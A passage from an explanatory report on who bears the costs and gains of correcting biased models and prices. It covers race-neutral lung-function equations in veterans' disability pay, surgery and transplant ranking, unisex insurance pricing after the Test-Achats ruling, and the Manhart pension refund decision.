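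Spece, Hee Wai and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Changing Race-Specific Equations for Lung Function Tests among Veterans*, studied a more suitable population of 44,892 veterans with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They estimated that some Black veterans could receive just under $400 more a month, or nearly $4,800 a year. This is close to the average gain in the other study, which suggests that the estimated amounts per person are reasonable even if the estimated number of people is not.

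Most US states use the American Medical Association's guides to rate workers' injuries, and employers and their insurers pay the compensation. *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) describes how the manufacturer Owens Corning argued in the 1990s that Black workers exposed to asbestos could not join a lawsuit in Baltimore because their lungs were not impaired enough by race-specific standards. A judge rejected the argument in 1999. Under a single standard, employers would pay more for Black workers like these and less for some White workers.

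Khazanchi and colleagues think the White workers who lose pay deserve consideration, and suggest accepting the old equations for a limited time. If the VA let nobody's pay fall during the changeover, the projected cost to taxpayers would rise from $0.81 billion a year to $1.38 billion. The researchers also insist that the old ratings were no more correct than the new ones. So a table that measures losses from current pay can identify who will notice a cut without establishing that they were entitled to the money.

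### Losses within the group that gains

Take a Black veteran from the earlier example who blows 2.3 litres instead of 2.5. The result falls from 74% of predicted to 68%. The VA rating rises from 10% to 30%, which is worth about $4,110 a year, but the firefighters' standard disqualifies anyone below 70%. A retired veteran gets a better pension, while one who works as a firefighter could lose far more in wages than the pension adds. A single column headed "impairment" would miss this difference because it would record the same change for both.

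Life insurers may charge people with more severe COPD a higher premium, and a worse grade can affect whether someone can join a clinical trial. Arjun Manrai, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that there were "dozens of other affected outcomes" the team couldn't quantify.

The most serious of these possible losses involves surgery. Before removing part of a lung to treat cancer, surgeons use spirometry to judge whether the patient can manage with what remains. HealthDay's *Removing Race Correction From Lung Function Test Changes Clinical Management* summarises a 2023 study by Sidra Bonner and colleagues, who examined the records of 515 African American patients in Michigan. Fifteen of the 16 hospitals that operated on such patients adjusted for race. When the researchers gave surgeons hypothetical cases with race-neutral results, the surgeons were less likely to recommend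 the more extensive operation for Black patients, and more likely to choose one that removes less lung but may be less effective against the cancer.

Spece and colleagues found a similar pattern. With a single equation, 11.1% of the Black veterans in their study (about 590) might be less likely to have part of a lung removed, while 8.1% of the White veterans (about 2,900) might be more likely to. A few Black veterans could also gain access to a transplant assessment or to a different operation that relieves severe COPD.

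It isn't clear whether fewer operations would be a loss. If the old equations overstated how strong Black patients' lungs were, some of those patients had surgery that was too dangerous for them. But if surgeons had learned from experience which results were safe, the new equation would deter them from operations that could save lives. Filling in this part of the table would take follow-up of patients whose surgeons chose differently, which reclassified test results can't replace.

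Jeffrey Sippel, a critical care doctor at the University of Colorado, told Harvard Public Health that a panel weighs many factors before lung cancer surgery, so one number rarely decides whether to operate. Bhakta replied, in effect, that one number often does decide a disability claim. A projected change in a disability rating is therefore more likely to happen than a projected change in surgery.

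### A waiting list, where gains and losses do cancel

Diao and colleagues also recalculated the order of the 1,399 people on the US lung-transplant waiting list at the start of 2020. Asian and Black candidates would have moved up 21 places on average, and Hispanic and White candidates would have moved down about four places. The total number of places gained equals the total lost, because a candidate can move up only by passing someone else.

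The average change in waiting time was small, about four days less for Asian and Black candidates and one day more for the others. But the candidate who gained most, a 72-year-old Black woman, would have moved up 150 places and waited 4.6 weeks less. The candidate who lost most, a 61-year-old White man, would have dropped 80 places and waited 2.5 weeks longer.

The new equation changed the scores of the 632 candidates with restrictive lung disease. Another 611 changed rank although their scores stayed the same. A developer who looked only at people whose scores had changed would miss about half of those affected. The transplant system no longer uses spirometry to rank candidates, but on any ranked list, changing some people's scores also changes other people's ranks.

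### Equal accuracy and the choice between equations

We could choose between the equations on accuracy alone if one were clearly better at identifying sick people. Diao and colleagues compared the two using the C statistic. For an outcome such as death, the C statistic is the probability that a randomly chosen person who died had a worse lung result than a randomly chosen person who didn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

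The change in C statistic from the old equation to the new one ranged from −0.008 to 0.011 across symptoms, hospital stays, new disease and deaths. The new equation was slightly better at identifying people who had stayed in hospital in the past year (0.584 against 0.573) and slightly worse at predicting deaths within 45 days on the transplant list (0.564 against 0.573).

Millions of diagnoses can change while accuracy, as measured by the C statistic, stays the same. The C statistic depends only on the order of patients, and dividing every Black patient's measurement by a larger prediction leaves those patients in nearly the same order. But more of them fall below a fixed cut-off. In a hypothetical group of 100 Black patients, 20 of them ill, the old equation might flag 8 of the ill and 4 of the healthy, and the new one 13 of the ill and 14 of the healthy. Diao and colleagues found this kind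 of trade-off at the lower limit of normal. For most outcomes, the new equation identified more true cases and produced more false positives among Black people, and fewer of both among Hispanic and White people.

Khazanchi and colleagues, by contrast, cite a growing number of studies in which race-neutral equations predict symptoms and hospital admissions better. The two views differ little, since any advantage in the larger comparison is tiny. A study of 24,662 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, summarised in epocrates' *Race-neutral equations enhance lung pathology detection in Black patients* (2025), provides more direct evidence. The new equation moved 19.2% of Black patients from normal to abnormal, and their FEV1 declined about as fast as that of patients whom both equations classed as abnormal. This suggests that many of them really were ill. But hospital patients are more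 likely to be ill than the general public, so the finding may not extend to all of the 2.3 million Black people in the national projection.

The equations are so close in accuracy that the choice between them has to depend on what the result is for. For judging fitness for work, the amount of air a person can move seems more relevant than how that amount compares with a racial average. Khazanchi and colleagues cite a 1974 study of 244 men exposed to asbestos, which found no racial difference in the breathing capacity needed for a given level of exertion. This is a strong argument for using a single standard in decisions about firefighting jobs and disability pay. The same reasoning also counts against adjusting for age and sex, which the new equation still does.

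For diagnosis, the relative harm of missed disease and false alarms matters more, and it may depend on whether the result leads to a cheap follow-up scan or a cancelled operation. It is also unclear whether race is a usable input at all. Aaron Baugh, a lung specialist in San Francisco, recalls in Harvard Public Health a worker with severe symptoms whose results were normal while the system listed him as Black. When the worker mentioned that one of his parents was White, staff changed the setting, and the same breath then showed significant disability. A respiratory therapist in Boston found that some patients gave different answers about their race on different visits.

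### Where lung testing stood in late 2026

The American Thoracic Society, the US professional body for lung specialists, recommended the race-neutral equation in 2023, but it can't compel anyone to use it. Doctors may not know which equation their spirometer uses, because the software applies it automatically. The kidney equation was easier to change, since laboratories already printed results with and without the race adjustment.

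Many institutions have switched. The University of Colorado adopted a similar equation in 2022, Boston Medical Center followed in 2024, and Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Assessments of Lung Function* reports the change there and at the University of California, San Francisco. International COPD guidance now also uses race-neutral values, according to CHEST Physician's *Updated GOLD report includes significant clinical implications for COPD management*.

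Early reports show small changes. A check of about 250 patients in Colorado found little change in who qualified for a transplant. In the US military, *Effects from using a race-neutral prediction equation for interpreting spirometry* (2025) reports that abnormal results rose from 9.8% to 11.6% among 155 people sent for testing before deployment, a net increase of about three people. These findings do not contradict the national projections, which concern the minority of people close to a cut-off, but they show why 12.5 million should not be read as a count of patients.

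The VA had converted about 30% of its lung laboratories when it paused the changeover in January 2024 because of the surgery study. David Au, a VA lung specialist, told Harvard Public Health that the department had worked to end racial disparities in lung cancer treatment and feared creating new ones. He hoped to finish a review in 2025. It is unclear whether the VA has since resumed the changeover nationally. NEJM's *Money and Misdiagnosis*, a 2026 podcast episode, describes how VA hospitals began dropping the race adjustment and found that it had also been costing Black veterans money.

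Disability rules have changed more slowly than hospital practice. In July 2025, Khazanchi and colleagues wrote that the VA and two federal workplace-safety agencies still required race-based equations in certain programmes. The American Medical Association's panel had agreed a year earlier to remove race from its guides, but the change was awaiting the next update. Social Security, the main federal disability scheme, already used one standard for everyone.

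This uneven adoption creates a loss that neither equation would cause alone. If a hospital adopts the new equation while a disability programme keeps the old one, a Black patient could be refused surgery because their lungs are rated too weak, and also refused a pension because they are rated too healthy. In August 2026 the American Thoracic Society (2026) was still discussing obstacles to the change, including lung cancer decisions. By November, KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) described a growing number of medical specialties and institutions moving away from race-based tools.

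### Columns for a table of gains and losses

A developer can use the headings on the left for other corrections, with a separate entry for each decision and each group. The entries here are for veterans' disability pay.

| Column | Black veterans | White veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Decision that changes | Yearly pay, by band of FEV1 | Yearly pay, by band of FEV1 |
| People the decision really reaches | Those with a lung claim linked to service; number unknown | Those with a lung claim linked to service; number unknown |
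| Projected number who gain | 216,000 | None |
| Projected number who lose | None | 150,000 |
| Average change per person affected | +$5,080 | −$3,500 |
| Largest change | +$27,600 | −$4,110 |
| Group total, with range | +$1.10 billion (0.58 to 1.61) | −$0.52 billion (0.13 to 0.92) |
| Who pays or saves | Taxpayers pay | Veterans pay and taxpayers save |
| Other effects on the same people | Some lose firefighting jobs or have less extensive cancer surgery | Some become eligible for firefighting or more extensive surgery |
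| Evidence that would change the entry | Number of actual claims; survival after surgery | Number of actual claims; survival after surgery |

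## Predicting who pays once sellers and buyers respond: unisex insurance

The lung-function projections were based on the assumption that nobody would change their behaviour because of the new equation. That is fairly safe for veterans, who can't take a disability claim to another department. Insurance customers, however, can cancel, buy less cover or switch firms, and insurers can redesign their policies. So the people who end up paying for a change in prices may not be those listed as losing in a table of gains and losses.

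Unisex pricing is the best-studied example because European insurers had to adopt it by a known date. It usually means ignoring a real difference between men and women, whereas correcting a model for a subgroup may remove an error. This affects how far the lessons of unisex pricing apply to corrected models.

### What happens when cheaper customers leave

The firm's 800 customers in group A cost 100 each, and its 200 customers in group B cost 140 each. A law now requires a single price, which is 108 if everyone stays. If 300 of the people in A value the cover at only 105, they will leave. The remaining 700 customers cost 78,000 in total, so the price has to rise to about 111.

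| | Customers in A | Customers in B | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | 800 | 200 | 100 | 140 |
| One price, everyone stays | 800 | 200 | 108 | 108 |
| One price, 300 leave | 500 | 200 | 111 | 111 |
| One price, all of A leaves | 0 | 200 | – | 140 |

A price that ignores risk is a bad deal for low-risk people, so some of them leave and the average cost of insuring those who remain goes up. Economists call this adverse selection. If everyone in A left, B's price would return to 140 and A would have no insurance, which is a form of levelling down.

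The 300 people who leave give up cover that was worth 105 to them and cost 100 to provide. They each lose 5, or 1,500 in total, which nobody in B receives. Economists call this an efficiency cost.

Even when insurers may charge each group its own price, they also face risks they can't see. *Redistribution by insurance market regulation* (Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild, 2009) describes the standard model, which builds on papers by Michael Hoy (1982) and by Keith Crocker and Arthur Snow (1986). Customers are either high-risk or low-risk, but the insurer sees only a category, such as sex, that is loosely related to risk. It therefore offers one policy with full cover and a cheaper one with a gap, such as a large sum the customer has to pay before the insurer does. The gap matters more to high-risk customers, so they choose full cover. Low-risk customers take the cheaper policy, though they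 would pay the true cost of closing the gap if they could prove that they were low-risk.

To keep high-risk customers from choosing the cheaper policy, the insurer can widen the gap in that policy's cover or use some of the low-risk customers' money to make full cover more attractive. The subsidy works best when there are few high-risk customers. If each low-risk customer contributes 1, each high-risk customer receives 9 in a category with 90 low-risk and 10 high-risk people, but only 1 in a category with 50 of each. If a ban merges the two categories, each high-risk customer receives about 2.3, so the insurer relies more on the gap. Low-risk people from the safer category then go without cover that the insurer could have given them cheaply. This waste is why Hoy, and Crocker and Snow, find that banning an informative category reduces efficiency.

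The overall loss from a ban can be small, though. If everyone has to buy the same policy, nobody can drop insurance or accept a gap in coverage, so a ban only redistributes money. The loss is also small if the category has little to do with risk. It can be small, too, if a slight gap in coverage is enough to separate most buyers by risk and a wider one adds almost nothing, because insurers then offer similar policies with or without the category.

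It tends to be larger when groups value the same cover differently. In *Demand heterogeneity in insurance markets*, Geruso (2017) found that men and women with the same medical spending risk had very different demand for health insurance, as did younger and older people with the same risk. With a single price, some of them end up in a plan they value at less than its cost.

### The Test-Achats ruling

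A 2004 European Union directive required insurers to charge men and women the same premiums and pay them the same benefits under new contracts. But Article 5(2) let member states allow differences if sex was a determining factor in the risk and accurate statistics supported them. Lima Rego (2015) explains in *Insurance segmentation as unfair discrimination* that this exemption was a compromise. The European Commission had proposed only a delay of up to six years, but the directive needed every member state's approval and that proposal didn't get it. All of them later used the exemption, at least for life insurance.

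Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, brought the challenge with two men who, according to *Injustice by Generalization*, paid more for life insurance than women of the same age. On 1 March 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exemption.

The Court reasoned that equal treatment means treating comparable situations alike, and that the directive treated men and women as comparable for insurance because it made equal premiums the rule. An exemption with no end date could let unequal premiums continue forever, which contradicted the directive's purpose. Lima Rego points out that the Court never decided whether pricing by sex is always discriminatory. It might have ruled differently if the legislature had declared from the start that men and women aren't comparable where their risks differ. The ruling is therefore weak support for the general view that it is unfair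 to base prices on accurate differences between groups.

The exemption ended on 21 December 2012, and only new contracts had to be unisex. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), a contract is new if the last consent it needs comes on or after that date. If an insurer made an offer in early December and the customer accepted it in January, the contract had to be unisex, but a policy that renewed automatically under its old terms didn't. Existing customers were therefore largely protected, and later buyers gained or lost instead.

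The guidelines still let insurers record customers' sex, use it to estimate total claims and set reserves, and aim their advertising at men or women. Insurers may also price on variables correlated with sex, provided these are "true risk factors in their own right". Employers' pensions come under a different directive, which allows unequal benefits when actuarial data justify them, although US courts had ruled out such differences decades earlier.

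It can be hard to tell a true risk factor from a stand-in for sex. The law firm Pinsent Masons advised insurers that pricing by shoe size would be unlawful because it would merely be a way to price by sex. Charging builders more could also be indirect discrimination, even if they crash more often, because most builders are men. The directive permits such a charge only if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

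### Forecasts for British drivers and what followed

The most widely quoted forecast is Oxera's *The use of gender in insurance pricing* (2010), which the Association of British Insurers commissioned. It predicted that unisex pricing would raise car insurance premiums by almost 25% for women under 25 and lower them by about 10% for men of that age. Insurers would not necessarily gain from this, because the two changes cancel out if young men had been paying about two and a half times as much in total premiums as young women.

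Oxera also predicted how insurers and customers would respond. Insurers might give more weight to occupation or engine size, look for new variables, add a safety margin to their prices, or advertise to the sex with lower claims. Young women might put off buying a car, and young men might choose a more powerful one. But Oxera thought customers were unlikely to leave the market in large numbers, since motor insurance is compulsory.

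The insurers who paid for the report had an interest in making a ban look expensive. Still, the main prediction came from a model of major insurers' policies and claims, and a later study of German drivers also found that young women would pay more and young men less.

The ban's actual effect on British premiums is harder to determine. Around the time of the change, InsuranceNewsNet's *Gender Neutral Insurance* expected increases of up to 30% for the youngest female drivers, but noted that other changes in the market were hiding the most extreme effects. Car insurance was getting cheaper generally, so a young woman's premium could rise by less than the forecast even if the ban added the full 25%.

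The average gap between men's and women's premiums was £27 just after the ban, according to figures from the comparison site Confused.com cited in Ledger Insights' *The impact of tech on insurance discrimination*. The Guardian's *How an EU gender equality ruling widened inequality* (2017) describes a "four-fold rise in premiums" for men since then. Men's premiums probably did not quadruple, but if the figure refers to the gap between the sexes, the gap grew to a little over £100.

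A gap of that kind doesn't show that insurers broke the rule, because men may drive more powerful cars or cover more miles, and insurers are still allowed to charge more for both. A better test compares quotes for people who differ in only one respect. Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, did this for occupation, using UK quotes from before and after the ban. Among young drivers, quotes for those in male-dominated occupations rose relative to quotes for those in female-dominated ones.

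Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance* reports that a premium index from the motoring company AA also suggested that insurers were giving more weight to occupation. The article also gives the opposing view of the credit rating agency Fitch, which argued that a person's job is a valid guide to how they drive. Fitch cited a survey in which occupation did not appear to be a substitute for sex, but the survey dates from 2011, before the ban, so it can't show what insurers did afterwards.

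### How other variables take over from sex

A variable can be both a real risk factor and a proxy for sex. Suppose an insurer covers 100 men and 100 women, and 80 of the men and 20 of the women drive fast cars. A woman with a slow car costs the insurer 300 on average. Driving a fast car adds 100 to that cost, and so does being a man.

If the insurer drops sex and recalculates its prices, it charges the average cost for each type of car. Men make up 80% of fast-car drivers, so they cost an average of 300 + 100 + 80, or 480, as a group. Slow-car drivers cost an average of 320. The extra charge for a fast car rises from 100 to 160, though the car itself still adds only 100 to claims.

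In 2011, the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a way to prevent this. The insurer includes sex when it estimates the effects of the other variables, then charges everyone the average effect of sex. Here, this adds 50 to everyone's price.

| | Fast car | Slow car | Average man pays | Average woman pays | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices that use sex | 500 for men, 400 for women | 400 for men, 300 for women | 480 | 320 | 160 |
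| Sex dropped | 480 | 320 | 448 | 352 | 96 |
| Pope and Sydnor's method | 450 | 350 | 430 | 370 | 60 |

All three sets of prices cover the total claims of 80,000. Men's choice of cars accounts for 60 of the original gap, and that part remains under either unisex method. The other 100 is the direct effect of sex, and 36 of it remains if an insurer simply drops that variable.

The substitution also changes who pays within each sex. A woman with a fast car used to pay 400. She pays 450 under Pope and Sydnor's method but 480 if the insurer only drops sex, because the model then uses her car as a proxy for being male. A man with a slow car gets the corresponding discount.

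Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, compared the two methods on about 37,700 policies from a German motor insurer in 2011. Their study simulates unisex prices, so it doesn't show what insurers charged after the ban. Under the old prices, women aged 21 to 25 paid about €129 a year less than comparable men. Middle-aged men and women paid roughly the same, and women in their early seventies paid about €37 more than men.

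For most ages, dropping sex gave almost the same prices as Pope and Sydnor's method, which means other variables did little to replace it. The exceptions were the young and the old, and young women in particular would have paid noticeably less than under a fully neutral price. Engine power predicts sex well among the young. At ages 21 to 25, men's cars averaged 78 kilowatts and women's 59. Aseervatham and colleagues add that an insurer can easily strengthen the effect, for example by charging for engine power differently at each age. In a separate simulation, a variable that had a correlation of 0.6 with sex, as in the fast-car example, restored about 30% of the direct effect of sex.

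Pope and Sydnor's results suggest that substitution is a problem mainly where a group differs sharply from others in what the insurer can still measure. An insurer has little reason to adopt their method voluntarily, because it predicts claims less accurately than dropping sex from the model does. The method also requires data on customers' sex. If a regulator bans collecting that data as well as using it, insurers can't apply the method and the regulator loses the best way to detect substitution, which is to check whether the charge for another variable increased once the insurer dropped sex, as the fast-car charge did.

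Insurers can also measure how people drive instead of using sex to predict it. Ledger Insights describes a British insurer called "drive like a girl", which accepts anyone willing to have a device in the car that monitors their driving. A careful young man can then get a low price, and a reckless young woman no longer benefits from other women's records. Drivers give up some privacy in return.

### A model in which nobody can leave

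An annuity turns a pension pot into an income for life. Women live longer on average, so at actuarially fair prices the same pot buys them a lower yearly income. Oxera found that £100,000 bought a 65-year-old man about £6,510 a year and a woman £6,111.

Finkelstein and colleagues modelled the effect of unisex pricing in the UK at a time when people with certain pension savings had to buy an annuity. Men couldn't respond by leaving the market, so the model isolates the effect insurers can have by redesigning their contracts.

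The researchers first estimated death rates from 12,160 people who had bought annuities at 65 from one large insurer. The data fitted a population of two types, short-lived and long-lived. At 65, short-lived people can expect to live another 8.8 years, and long-lived people another 23.2. About 61% of the men and 82% of the women are long-lived, which makes women's life expectancy about three years longer. An insurer can see a customer's sex but not their type. Long-lived customers are high-risk because the insurer pays them for longer.

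Suppose first that everyone has to take the same product, a level income for life. A pot of £100,000 then buys a man payments worth about £92,900 on average and a woman payments worth about £107,100. Men lose 7.1% of their retirement wealth, and women gain 7.1%.

Suppose insurers can now offer a second annuity that pays more at first and less later. Short-lived people like it because they will probably die before the payments get small. Long-lived people mostly prefer the level income. By choosing the second annuity, short-lived people avoid part of the cost of supporting long-lived ones. A larger share of men than women are short-lived, so men as a group lose less.

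Savings limit how well insurers can separate the two types, because a long-lived person could buy the second annuity and save some of the early payments for old age. If insurers could see people's savings and base contracts on them, they could separate the types almost perfectly by cutting payments only once buyers reach their late nineties, and the ban would transfer nothing from men to women. Because they can't, they have to let payments fall sooner and still subsidise the long-lived.

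The size of the transfer depends on risk aversion, meaning how much people dislike an uneven or uncertain income.

| Risk aversion | Men lose under one fixed contract | Men lose after redesign | Share of transfer undone | Efficiency cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 7.1% | 2.1% | 71% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 3.4% | 53% | 0.02% |
| 5 (high) | 7.1% | 4.1% | 43% | 0.02% |

All losses and costs are shares of retirement wealth. Finkelstein and colleagues report that redesign can undo up to half of the transfer and that men lose at least 3% in most cases. This summary roughly fits the two higher levels of risk aversion, but at the lowest level redesign undoes much more. The transfers here are the smallest the model allows in an efficient market. The true transfer could be as high as 7.1%, depending on how insurers compete.

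The table assumes equal numbers of men and women, but about 70% of buyers in the real market were men. With that mix and a risk aversion of 3, each woman gains 4.8% instead of 3.4%, while each man loses only about 2.1%, because more men share the cost. Any correction can similarly help each member of a small subgroup a lot while leaving everyone else only slightly worse off, if a large group shares the loss.

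The efficiency cost is tiny, at most £38 on a pot of £100,000, but it rises when insurers have less freedom to vary payments. In a version where payments could only rise or fall at a constant yearly rate, with a risk aversion of 3, the transfer shrank from 3.4% to about 2.3% and the efficiency cost rose more than fivefold, to 0.14%. Under this restriction, insurers have to reduce payments at every age to discourage long-lived people, including at the ages when short-lived people need the money.

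The percentages are less certain than the mechanism. British insurers mostly sold annuities with level or rising payments, and few real contracts resembled those in the model. The model also omits people's wish to leave money to their families, and only 1,216 of the annuitants in the data were women. But the model shows that even if a law requires equal prices for men and women on every contract, much of the expected transfer between them may not happen.

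### When customers can leave

Finkelstein and colleagues expect larger efficiency costs in voluntary markets, where men who dislike the unisex price can choose not to buy. German pensions are a useful comparison because customers could leave but insurers could hardly redesign the product. From January 2006, nearly seven years before the Test-Achats ruling took effect, German law required private pensions to use unisex pricing to qualify for state subsidies. Payments from subsidised pensions weren't allowed to fall over time, which ruled out the second type of annuity in the model. Men could still buy an unsubsidised annuity priced by sex.

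Von Gaudecker and Weber (2006), in *Mandatory Unisex Policies and Annuity Pricing*, compared contracts from 28 insurers. The contracts all started on the same day, but customers had signed them either just before or just after unisex pricing became mandatory. After the change, the average guaranteed payout was €4.41 a month (7.3%) lower for men but only €0.66 (1.2%) higher for women.

Men had been paying about 60% of the contributions. If that share had stayed the same, a break-even unisex price would have cost men about €2 a month and saved women about €3. The actual price makes sense only if insurers expected nearly 90% of contributions to come from women. If the men stayed, insurers would at first have kept most of what the men lost, although they later had to share some of their surplus with customers. *Injustice by Generalization* mentions a similar view, that the insurance industry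 was the real winner from the later European rule.

These prices show only what insurers expected. Anecdotal reports suggest that many men hurried to sign contracts in late 2005, so the shortage of male buyers may have been partly temporary. Some insurers may also have added a margin because they were unsure who would buy, in which case the prices overstate how many men they expected to leave. Customers could partly protect themselves by shopping around, since the highest and lowest offers differed by almost 18% of the average payout.

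German health insurance provides better evidence of what customers did. About a tenth of Germans have private cover. Most of the others belong to the public system, where contributions depend on income and never depended on sex. Huang and Salm (2020), in *The effect of a ban on gender-based pricing on risk selection*, used a national survey from 2004 to 2015, before and after the Test-Achats ruling took effect, to follow people who could choose between the two systems.

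Before the ban, women were 0.7 percentage points less likely than comparable men to switch to private insurance in a given year. The ban narrowed that gap by 0.4 points, mainly because fewer men switched. Men's premiums rose sharply while women's stayed about the same or rose slightly, so women's premiums fell by 5.8% relative to men's.

Huang and Salm advise caution about the premiums because the survey didn't record what each plan covered. Rising medical costs could also have pushed up everyone's premiums and hidden a saving for women. Their finding on switching is more reliable because the gap between men and women had been steady for years before the ban and changed most among people with a real choice. The gap disappeared for the self-employed but did not clearly change for civil servants, who get such large subsidies for private insurance that the ban made little difference to their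 decision.

The ban applied only to private insurance, but it may also have benefited members of the public system. Men who stayed in that system were often healthy and well paid, so they probably contributed more than they cost. The researchers couldn't measure this benefit directly because they had no data on medical spending, and they found no clear change in visits to the doctor.

### When the lesson applies to a corrected model

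If customers can leave, a firm may have no choice about who pays for a correction. In the original pricing error, A pays 100 and costs 110, while B pays 140 and costs 100. A rival that knows the true costs can offer B 120 and still make a profit. The first firm is then left with A and loses 8,000. A single price of 108 would also fail, because the rival could offer B 105. Once B has gone, the firm has to charge A 110 to break even.

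Competition tends to make each group pay its own cost, whether or not anyone thinks that fair. A firm that wants to divide the cost differently needs customers who can't easily leave, rivals who don't know about the error, or a law that binds its rivals too.

A correction that makes prices accurate is stable in such a market, even if A's members resent it. If some of them decide that cover isn't worth 110 and leave, the others' price doesn't change, because each group's premiums already cover its own costs. But if B costs more to insure and a firm or legislature wants B to pay less, the low-cost group has a reason to leave and insurers have a reason to avoid B.

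Equal prices don't remove that incentive. *The goal of risk equalization in regulated competitive health insurance markets* describes how insurers can respond by offering worse versions of the services costly patients need, or by advertising selectively. B then bears part of the cost through worse care, even though nobody in B pays a higher premium.

Governments often deal with this by setting up a fund that moves money between insurers. When A costs 100, B costs 140 and everyone pays 108, the fund could collect 8 for every customer in A and pay out 32 for every customer in B. It would take in and pay out 6,400, and an insurer would earn the same on a customer from either group. *A framework for ex-ante evaluation of the potential effects of risk equalization* treats such payments as a complement to price rules, because without the payments, price rules give insurers an incentive to select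 customers. But the fund doesn't stop people in A from giving up insurance. For German pensions, von Gaudecker and Weber conclude that only compulsory participation or even larger subsidies would keep both sexes in the same market. Larger subsidies would shift the cost to taxpayers.

The loss of customers matters much less for patients waiting for a transplant or for Amsterdam's welfare applicants, because they have nowhere else to go. A count that assumes people won't change their behaviour is therefore a better guide to who will be worse off. Some people may still respond, such as those who don't apply for welfare because they fear an investigation, and they would then be missing from the city's figures.

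Substitute variables are a problem even without competition, as with the school that dropped nationality from its admissions model but kept postcode. A public agency should therefore compare the weight on each remaining variable before and after the change, as an insurance regulator should. Recalibrating each group separately, where the law allows it, avoids the problem.

If users can leave, a developer can forecast a range instead of a single figure, from the result if everyone stays to the result if everyone who now overpays leaves. In the example with a single price, B's price ranges from 108 to 140. For the German pensions, the range would have run from a gain of about 5% for women to no gain. Insurers offered them 1.2%, much closer to the lower end.

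## Deciding whether past losses are made good: pensions and kidney transplants

A forecast of who will pay for a correction counts costs only from the day the correction is made. By then the error may have cost a group money for years, and a firm that changes only its future prices does not compensate the group for that loss.

In the original price example, each of B's 200 members overpays by 40 a year. Over three years that comes to 120 each, or 24,000 in total. The same error gave each of A's 800 members a discount of 10 a year, so if A pays the money back, each of its members owes 30. The firm could also correct only future prices, or phase in the new prices over a year to soften the rise for A.

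| | B's members | A's members | The firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only the future | Pay 100 from now on; lose 120 each | Pay 110 from now on; keep 30 each | Pays nothing |
| Phase in over a year | Pay 120, then 100; lose 140 each | Pay 105, then 110; keep 35 each | Pays nothing |
| Repair the past, A pays | Pay 100; get 120 back | Pay 110, plus 30 once | Pays nothing |
| Repair the past, the firm pays | Pay 100; get 120 back | Pay 110; keep 30 each | Pays 24,000 |

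Phasing in is the most expensive choice for B, because the error continues at half strength for another year.

Charging A's members 30 each takes back exactly what they gained only if A's membership hasn't changed. Someone who joined last month would pay 30 for a discount they never had, while someone who left last month would keep theirs. Current members could also leave to avoid the charge if a rival offers them cover at 110.

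The size of the debt also depends on what the price should have been. If B should have paid its own cost of 100, the firm owes it 24,000. If the law had required a single price of 108 all along, each member of B overpaid by 32 a year, and the debt is 19,200.

### Why the Court rejected higher contributions for women

The American pension cases raised all these questions. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, which had 10,000 male and 2,000 female employees, paid the same monthly pension to men and women of the same age, seniority and salary. But it took 14.84% more from the women's pay for the pension fund because women live longer on average. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against any individual because of sex.

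Much of the argument depended on the word "individual". Many women die younger than the average man. These women took home less pay throughout their careers to fund a longer retirement that they didn't live to have. The Department replied that nobody can tell in advance which women these will be, and that men will have to subsidise women unless all women pay more.

The Court left fairness between whole classes to Congress, which had already decided against classifying workers by sex. It added that a white baby born in 1973 could expect to live 6.3 years longer than a nonwhite baby, yet a law meant to make race irrelevant at work could hardly allow contributions based on race. Group insurance also includes subsidies that few people object to. Healthy workers help pay for the sick, and unmarried workers help pay for married workers' pensions. The Court thought that "nothing more than habit"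 made one subsidy seem less fair than another.

The subsidy in dispute was small for each man. There were five men for every woman, so if men and women had earned the same and the plan had charged everyone the average rate, each man's contribution would have risen by about 2.5% and each woman's would have fallen by about 10.8%. The true subsidy may have been even smaller, because the plan also paid benefits to surviving spouses, and the wives of male employees were likely to outlive the husbands of female ones.

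Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented, joined by William Rehnquist. Burger wrote that insurers had used separate tables for men and women since at least 1843, and that because nobody can know how long a person will live, relying on sound statistics is as close as a pension plan can get to treating people individually. He also found it odd that the ruling still let an employer give each retiree an equal sum to spend on the open market, where insurers could pay women less per month. This oddity comes mostly from the statute, which governs employers but not insurers.

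### Why the women got no refund

The Department had already moved to equal contributions in January 1975, after California passed a law against unequal ones. A lower court had also ordered a refund of what women had overpaid during the 33 months from April 1972. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that order by seven votes to one, even though it normally presumes that victims of job discrimination should recover what they lost.

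One reason was that a careful administrator could have believed in good faith that the plan was lawful, because the courts had not addressed the question and federal agencies disagreed about it. An administrator could even have thought it illegal to make men pay more than their share. The Court also saw no sign that other employers would change their plans only if threatened with refunds.

The Court was more worried about who would pay. A pension fund sets aside enough money to cover the pensions it expects to owe. If it has to refund contributions, it owes the same pensions but has less money to pay them. Retired workers then get less than they expected, or current workers pay more. The Court called these people "innocent third parties". About 50 million Americans belonged to pension plans other than Social Security, and a precedent for refunds could have threatened some of those plans.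 The Court noted that Congress had also been careful, phasing in some rules of its 1974 pension law over a decade.

Thurgood Marshall, the only justice who voted for the refund, objected that little of this applied to Los Angeles. The Department expected the money to come from city revenues. The award was a small percentage of what the women had paid in, and nobody had claimed it would endanger the plan. A federal agency had issued rules against such plans in April 1972, and the Department could have started setting money aside once the women filed their complaint in June 1973.

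The majority answered that it couldn't base its ruling on the facts of one plan. Marshall seems to have been right about Los Angeles, though the majority's reasons are better suited to a rule for every fund in the country. But if the refund had come from city revenues, residents would presumably have covered it through taxes or water bills, and they had no more say in the pension plan than the male employees did.

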